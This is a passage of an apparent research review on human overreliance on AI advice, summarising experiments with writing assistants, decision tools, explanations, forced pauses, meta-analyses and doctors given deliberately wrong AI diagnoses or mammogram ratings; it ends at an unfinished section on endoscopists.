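A pilot study of eight people is a further reason for caution. In the pilot, 22 per cent of the suggestions that the short-video group accepted were faulty, compared with 11 per cent for the long-video group, which is the opposite of what the main experiment found. With so few people, one or two careless writers could have produced this result. But Rismani and colleagues used the pilot to decide how many people to recruit, and the reversal shows how much this measure can vary between small groups.

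Five more minutes of explanation did not appear to make these writers better at catching mistakes. It may have made them worse, but testing that would require a larger study with balanced groups.

The assistant was already dated when the paper appeared in 2026. It suggested a phrase or a sentence at a time, whereas people now ask chatbots for a complete letter. Several participants said they felt in control partly because the suggestions were short, and one contrasted CoAuthor with ChatGPT, which "just writes the whole thing". The findings about control and ownership may not hold for tools that write the whole text.

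### Knowing where a system fails

Explaining how a system works helps an overseer only if the explanation shows where the system is likely to go wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing when it errs, and studies how people learn the second. Its central idea is the error boundary, which separates the inputs a system gets right from those it gets wrong, so a user who knows the boundary can tell when to override the system.

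They tested this with a game for paid online workers. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that computed the correct answer, with no gain or loss. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

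With these payments, accepting Marvin's answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Suppose 100 objects come down the line and 20 of them are small circles. The table shows what a worker could expect to earn in total, depending on where Marvin makes its errors.

| Where Marvin is wrong | Accept every answer | Accept all except on small circles |
|---|---|---|
| On every small circle and nothing else | $0.00 | $3.20 |
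| On one object in five, at random | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| On 85% of small circles and 15% of everything else | −$1.80 | $0.80 |

Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time in the top two rows. When all the errors fall on small circles, knowing this is worth $3.20. When the errors are random, there is no pattern to learn, and no way of choosing between the answers earns anything on average. In the bottom row, the rule about small circles still helps, but even someone who follows it perfectly will accept 12 wrong answers.

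The actual workers could learn a simple boundary. One worker, whose version of Marvin failed on every small circle, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out after about 45 rounds that colour made no difference. Workers earned less when the boundary combined two rules, such as red squares and small circles, and generally less when the objects had more features. With the error rates in the bottom row of the table, the share of workers who made the right choice stayed close to 50 per cent.

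These results probably overstate the workers' ability to learn. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, which may also have removed some slow learners. Workers in the game also found out after every choice whether they had been right, which seldom happens to someone who sends out a letter or a report.

A worker who heard that Marvin's camera blurs small round things could infer the rule about small circles at once. Hearing that Marvin compares each object with thousands of labelled photographs would not have helped, because that describes a mechanism without giving a reason to treat one object differently from the next. What the drivers learned about the radar was like the fact about the camera, while the long video about CoAuthor was more like the explanation about the photographs.

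Knowing how the assistant failed could have helped those writers. The software chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so writers could not have predicted them from the topic or the request. But it spoiled two in each set of five and was instructed to put the mistake near the beginning, so a writer who knew this could have read the first eight words of all five and ruled out two. Nobody has tested this by telling another group where the mistakes were but nothing about how the assistant works. Even then, the knowledge would only have saved effort, because an attentive reader could see these mistakes without help.

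Reading attentively helps less against a fluent false claim. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, note that people may even treat a natural tone and clear structure as signs that a text is credible. *Behavior descriptions* are one way to give a writer another reason to check. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term for short accounts of how well a system does on particular groups of cases. Developers would produce these accounts by testing the system, then share them with users.

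How well this would work for a language model depends on which requests it gets wrong. If most of its mistakes are on a recognisable kind of request, a short warning could help a great deal. If it also makes a fair number of mistakes elsewhere, users will be like the workers who never got far above 50 per cent, and the warning may make them less careful with other requests.

The press officer's assistant had at least one failure simple enough for users to learn, which was that it mixed up outcomes when a trial measured several. An office that kept a record of its corrections could find this pattern without anyone understanding the model, but it would have to check again after every update. In earlier work, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of a system can lead people to make worse decisions if it makes new errors in cases where they had learned to trust the old version.

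## Explanations and forced pauses in decision tools

An office can keep a record of its assistant's failures, but whoever reads the next draft still has to remember it at the right moment. Some designers have therefore tried to build the help into the tool, either by having it explain its advice or by making users think before they see the advice. The main experiments on these designs appeared between 2018 and 2022 and used price models, text classifiers and simulated advisers. Experiments with generative AI came later, and a pooled analysis of them appeared in October 2026.

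### Seeing inside a price model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Four in five had help from a statistical model, which used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some saw only the model's predicted price, while others also saw its formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups that had a model came from how the model was presented.

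After ten practice apartments, each worker priced twelve more. Workers with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had unusually many bathrooms for one bedroom. One had two, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model overpriced both because it added the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

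People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. On average, everyone would have done better by copying the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

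A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, had similar results. Judging by the test statistics, the effect on the three-bathroom apartment was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third of one in the second, so the harm was modest.

The result is awkward for the case for transparency because the formula contained the clue to the failure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula to design the odd apartments, since the $350,000 it added per bathroom made it easy to see where the model would go wrong. The workers were shown the same figure. An explanation can point to a system's failures and still not help a busy user, who has to stop and work out its implications.

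The researchers suspected two causes. People busy with the numbers in the formula may have overlooked the odd layout. Participants may also have stayed close to their own earlier guess at the model's prediction, an effect called anchoring. Those who could see the formula had guessed the inflated prediction fairly accurately, while the others had guessed too low and so started from a more sensible figure.

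A later experiment with 800 people dropped the guessing step and showed half of them a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the notice, people who saw the formula still did worse (p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the notice, the formula made no significant difference. That fits information overload but doesn't prove it, because the notice also asked people to consider the layout, which would have helped anyone who had seen the third bathroom and assumed that the model had allowed for it.

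### Explanations that persuade

Many tools explain one piece of advice at a time instead of showing a whole formula. Earlier studies had found that such explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

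Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation, and for logic questions it gave a sentence or two of argument.

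On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88 per cent when highlighting was added. No explanation, even one prepared by a person, made people significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

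Book reviews were an exception, as people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes and learned to discount it. Explanations may do less harm to people who are skilled enough at the task to recognise a bad answer.

The logic questions most resemble what a chatbot does. One of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, all in the same tone. The arguments for bad advice were therefore as polished as those for good advice, and a person could tell good advice from bad only by working through the question.

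The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain recommendations, but their final answers were no more accurate. People who reject a recommendation still have to find the right answer, and seeing an argument for each side doesn't give them the skill to choose. They still liked the two-sided explanations when an expert had prepared them. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of those shown the expert-prepared explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those shown only its confidence.

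### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they are likely to gain, rather than simply trusting any answer that comes with a reason. They point out that in earlier studies, reading the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no new reason to check.

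A simplified version of their reasoning fits into one line. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *V* the value of a right answer, and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the right answer. Checking is worth it if

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, a right answer pays $1, and a minute of effort feels like a loss of 10 cents. Checking the advice then gains 20 cents on average, so it is worth at most two minutes of effort.

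| Situation | Minutes to check | Accept unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, with or without an explanation | 1 | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| Hard task, no explanation | 5 | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Hard task, explanation that is slow to follow | 4 | $0.80 | $0.60 |
| Hard task, explanation that is quick to follow | 1 | $0.80 | $0.90 |
| Hard task, no explanation, right answer pays $3 | 5 | $2.40 | $2.50 |

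The explanation changes which choice is better only on the hard task and when the explanation is quick to follow. A higher reward can have the same effect without an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right four times in five. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the answer was wrong, the path ran through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the AI in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium-sized ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium-sized mazes too.

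They then varied how much effort it took to follow the explanation. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall ever accepted a wrong answer. That group is very small, but the direction of the effect matches the other experiments.

Higher pay also reduced overreliance in an experiment with 114 people. The same participants accepted fewer wrong AI answers when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. This is hard to reconcile with the view that overreliance is an unavoidable bias, because people were evidently able to check more when they had a financial reason to.

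The path through a maze is an unusual explanation, though, because anyone can confirm that the answer is right by following the path to the exit without meeting a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that an answer is right, and neither does a fluent argument, which can support a wrong answer to a logic question. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path, whereas no one can guarantee that a language model's reasons will be visibly flawed whenever its answer is wrong.

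The effort of checking also doesn't fully explain the apartment results. People who saw the formula did worse than those who never saw it. If the formula had only been too much trouble to use, they could have ignored it and done just as well, so it must have distracted or misled them.

The maze results suggest that the press officer should ask for evidence that is quick to check. If the assistant put the matching row of the results table beside each figure in its summary, the officer could see in seconds that the 40 per cent referred to admissions. A paragraph explaining why the assistant had chosen that figure would give the officer more to check.

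If the advice is right 99 per cent of the time, however, a check in the example gains only one cent on average, enough to justify six seconds of effort. The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who suffers from a mistake, so skipping the check can be sensible for the user but bad for others. In the example, the officer gives up the time to check, while the newspaper's readers get the false claim if nobody does.

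### Making people decide first, ask or wait

If people skip a check because it takes effort, a tool can make skipping harder. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. In the first, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. In the second, they had to click a button to see the AI's advice. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice and were told that the AI was processing the image.

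Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals, and explained its suggested replacements with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. The analysis included 199 online workers, who each tried up to two of the designs. For comparison, some saw the advice and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

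| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced to decide first, ask or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced designs reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient (p = 0.003). On the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides little basis for choosing among them.

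People without an AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Those who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice could have kept their own correct answers, so some may have abandoned them, or thought less carefully because they knew advice was coming.

Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues note this drawback when they discuss the experiment.

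Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the more effective designs less, but the evidence is mixed. Workers who preferred or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. But when workers rated how much they wanted to use the system often, the forced designs averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale and the designs that gave advice immediately averaged 3.8, which was not a significant difference. Workers rated the forced designs as more complex but the task as no more difficult.

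The benefit was also uneven between people who scored high and low on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among high scorers, the share of complete decisions that were right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 per cent with forcing. Among low scorers it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. On the simpler choice of ingredient, both groups improved by a similar amount. People may still lack the motivation or knowledge that a harder decision needs, even when a pause gives them a chance to think.

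The apartment study adds some support for deciding first. In its third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then revised their prices with its help. With this order, seeing the model's formula did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the odd layouts during the first round. But this result comes from comparing separate experiments, and people could also see their own earlier price, which served as an anchor.

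Interest in forced pauses has grown with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build "strategic points of friction" into agents so that the people overseeing them stop and think. The meal experiment supports trying this, but its pauses came before a single decision in a session of about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show what happens after months of use. People who must approve one step after another may also stop reading what they approve.

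### What happens on average

On average, people working with an AI do not achieve synergy, the most demanding level of oversight. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better (*g* = −0.23).

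People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from work by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People recognised 81 per cent of birds alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, task skill matters for oversight even when the AI does most of the work.

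The negative average does not mean that a given workplace should remove the person, because the results varied widely and almost none of the variation was due to chance. Tasks that involved choosing between options showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Creative tasks showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but so few experiments covered them that the gain could be due to chance. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers knew afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while an employer often has to choose without knowing.

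An average score also doesn't show which errors people fix. With the hotel reviews, people working with the AI got four fewer answers right in every hundred than the AI alone. That would be the result whether they corrected five of the AI's mistakes and spoiled nine of its correct answers, or corrected none and spoiled four. Vaccaro and colleagues also count only the kinds of performance that each experiment measured, and acknowledge that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation.

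Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to these results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a possible reason, based on a reanalysis of the same 74 papers. When people received explanations and also found out whether their answers were right, human–AI combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI alone. Without this feedback, combinations with explanations tended to do worse. The comparison is tentative because feedback wasn't randomly assigned across the studies. In the experiment with reviews and logic questions, people found out after every answer whether they had been right, and they did better with the AI than either did alone. This happened with or without explanations, so feedback may matter more than explanations.

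The pattern is much the same with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative systems only, using AI agents to find papers, extract the figures and combine them. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

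These figures need some caution because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process and found signs that small studies may exaggerate the benefit over people alone. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems studied are probably older than the ones people use now.

One result differed from 2024: people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation than when it didn't (p = 0.002). The problem that Bansal and colleagues raised applies here too. People again gained most where the AI was stronger than they were, and in those cases an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree would also improve their results. The analysis measured performance rather than overreliance, so it can't show whether people caught more of the AI's errors.

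Dividing the work looked more promising. In experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, the combination did better against both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work would also require the person to understand which parts of the job the AI can safely do, rather than whether each piece of advice is right.

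## Doctors trained in AI who received wrong advice

Most of the online workers who priced apartments or traced mazes probably had no professional skill at the task. Doctors have years of practice at diagnosis, and a hospital can also teach them what language models do well and how to check their answers. Such AI literacy training is an obvious safeguard, and the EU's AI Act includes a provision on it.

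### Six cases, three with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources, whenever they wanted.

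Twenty-two of the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The other 22 got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

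The doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed next steps. Naming the best diagnosis as most likely earned 18 points and naming a reasonable alternative earned 9, while a correct item elsewhere earned one point, so the score depended heavily on that choice. The three doctors who graded the answers did not know which advice each participant had received.

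Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three came with wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other vignettes, the gap on the three with wrong advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

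### What the trial compared

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it protected them from wrong advice. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25, which would make the training valuable. Sánchez (2026) makes the same criticism in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to give right and wrong advice to both trained and untrained doctors and compare the losses. The trial does show that doctors can complete 20 hours of training and still follow errors they had the knowledge to catch.

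The trial also had no group without access to ChatGPT. Qazi (2026), in a talk summary titled *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14 points as a loss relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The 14 points therefore include any benefit that group got from right advice, as well as any harm from wrong advice.

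A companion trial, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), gives an idea of how much right advice helps. It was designed to compare trained doctors who had access to ChatGPT-4o with trained doctors who had only the standard resources, and Qazi puts the improvement at 27.5 points. If right advice adds 27.5 points to a case, replacing it with wrong advice in half the cases would lower the average by about 14, even if the wrong advice did no harm. The close match with the observed 14-point drop may be a coincidence, since the two trials had different participants. But it means the observed drop is a poor estimate of how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with none.

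Qazi credits the 27.5-point gain to AI literacy training, but everyone in the trial had the training and only access to ChatGPT varied. Comparison with a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, gives one indirect hint that training helps doctors benefit from good advice. In that trial, which did not test training, 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The model and the doctors also differed, so training is only one possible reason for the larger gain in Pakistan.

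### Giving up a right answer

The harm from wrong advice is easier to see when researchers know what each doctor would have answered alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the advice of CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

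In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. The doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them. They had all committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the forced pauses that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Deciding first therefore offers only partial protection. Seeing the advice first may be worse, since the researcher Xu reports in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that physicians deferred more to an AI when its recommendation came before their own judgment.

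The citations made a large difference in both directions:

| | Doctor thought a citation supported the AI | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 | 2 of 25 |

This complicates the earlier advice that the press officer should ask for evidence that is quick to check. A path through a maze proves the answer, but a textbook passage can be accurate and still seem to support the wrong diagnosis. But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been tempting for other reasons, and a doctor who finds an answer tempting may also judge its sources more generously.

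Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### How far experience protects

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the rating shown with each image came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

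| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious an image was, an error that would tend to send healthy women for needless tests.

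The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. If the AI were wrong in 1 per cent of cases, these figures imply that inexperienced radiologists would rate 79 per cent of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82 per cent. A hospital whose system rarely errs could therefore learn little from everyday results about who would catch a mistake.

Diagnostic Imaging reported that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have rated correctly alone. The AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists than of how often it does.

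*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, does have the missing baseline, because its nine readers examined brain scans both with and without an AI's marks. Some marks pointed to harmless features that the AI had mistaken for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Since the two groups did equally well without the AI, the difference may have had more to do with confidence in their own judgment than with skill at reading these scans, though nine readers are too few to be sure.

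Experienced doctors can also be too sceptical. In a study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors who disagreed with the AI accepted its answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior residents. When they rejected it, the professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents in 14 of 30, and the junior residents in 8 of 48. Training in the specialty seems to have helped doctors choose when to overrule the AI, but all three groups were wrong more often than right when they did.

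### Cancers the AI left unmarked

An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this with eye-tracking cameras in 2026. Sánchez reviews their work, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it in more detail. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas.

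In 14 of the cases, the AI had missed a cancer. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent. Their eyes also came to rest on a spot less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and stayed there for less time, 0.54 seconds on average instead of 0.56.

Together, those two changes mean that readers looked about 10 per cent less, while the share of cancers they caught fell by nearly half. So readers mostly kept looking when the AI marked nothing, but they probably often saw the cancer and decided it was harmless. This fits automation bias better than complacency. Readers could still have skipped a few cancers altogether without it showing in the averages.

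The missing marks may not explain the whole drop. The readers also correctly cleared 39 per cent of the cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm, compared with 21 per cent without it. Both changes would follow if the readers had become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, when they all used the AI. Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than a firm finding because the study was small and its cases contained an unusual number of AI errors.

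### More cancers found with less work

AI can still improve screening. The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which Sánchez summarises. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

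Interval cancers, which surface before a woman's next screening, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI failed to mark, the rate should have been higher with AI. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected at screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

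MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women may be overdiagnosed. The results for reading with AI also don't show whether radiologists keep their ability to read without it.

### How benefit and harm can both be real

The eye-tracking result and MASAI are compatible because the eye-tracking result concerns patients whose cancer the AI missed, while MASAI concerns everyone who was screened. A short calculation shows how much results for these two groups can differ.

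The numbers come from the dermatology experiment, with some rounding. Suppose doctors are right 70 per cent of the time alone. When they are wrong and the AI is right, they switch to the right answer 65 per cent of the time. When they are right and the AI is wrong, they give up the right answer 35 per cent of the time. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the change in the share of right answers is

(1 − *e*) × 0.30 × 0.65 − *e* × 0.70 × 0.35.

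The table applies this to 1,000 cases, of which the doctors would get 700 right alone.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 193 | 2 | 891 |
| 10% | 176 | 25 | 851 |
| 30% | 137 | 74 | 763 |
| 50% | 98 | 123 | 675 |

The AI helps doctors on average as long as it is wrong less than about 44 per cent of the time. But whatever its error rate, doctors who get wrong advice are right in about 46 per cent of those cases, compared with 70 per cent if they had worked alone. A more accurate system gives wrong advice about fewer patients, but it doesn't make doctors any better at recognising that advice as wrong.

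The last two rows match the experiments with planted errors. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the ratings wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases. Researchers need error rates like these to measure the effect with a few dozen doctors, but an average score from such an experiment is weak evidence of how doctors would perform with a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

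The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. In the dermatology experiment, CORA was wrong 20 per cent of the time when doctors had answered wrongly and 9 per cent of the time when they had answered correctly, so it helped less where they most needed it. Overall, it was wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, and the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, a little less than the formula predicts. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

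The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) is also concerned that doctors may check less as a system improves. If the doctors in the first row stopped checking and gave up every right answer that the AI contradicted, they would lose 7 right answers instead of 2, and the average would hardly change. A hospital that tracks only average accuracy would probably not notice that its doctors had stopped checking. Counting right answers also treats all errors as equal, although correcting several harmless misdiagnoses does not make up for missing one melanoma.

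### Teaching doctors where the system fails

The course in Pakistan taught critical evaluation in general. It might have worked better if it had shown doctors the mistakes that ChatGPT tends to make. Dratsch instead suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that users learn about the system's reasoning process. That may not be enough, since writers in the cover-letter experiment who learned how their assistant worked did not catch more mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of how a system performs as a possible remedy, which is closer to teaching users about its typical mistakes.

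The closest thing to a test is a follow-up trial from Qazi's research programme, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors trained in AI diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

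Like the red notice about unusual layouts in the apartment study, the lights direct attention to a doubtful case at the moment of decision, so the doctor doesn't have to remember where the system fails. But if all three models behind the lights make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside wrong advice and has less reason to check it than if there were no light. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other models to detect than errors that language models make on their own.

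Medical students are also beginning to learn about AI's failures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before practising with a chatbot. A proper test of this teaching would show some clinicians a file of the system's real mistakes, give others general training of the same length, and then give both groups wrong advice. Nobody seems to have run such a test yet.

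## Endoscopists working without AI after a period with it

Those experiments tested doctors while AI advice was available. Hospitals also need to know whether months of working with AI weaken their doctors' ability to work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. Research teams in Poland, Norway and Japan measured how well endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, found growths without AI after they had started using it.

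### What the doctor looks for

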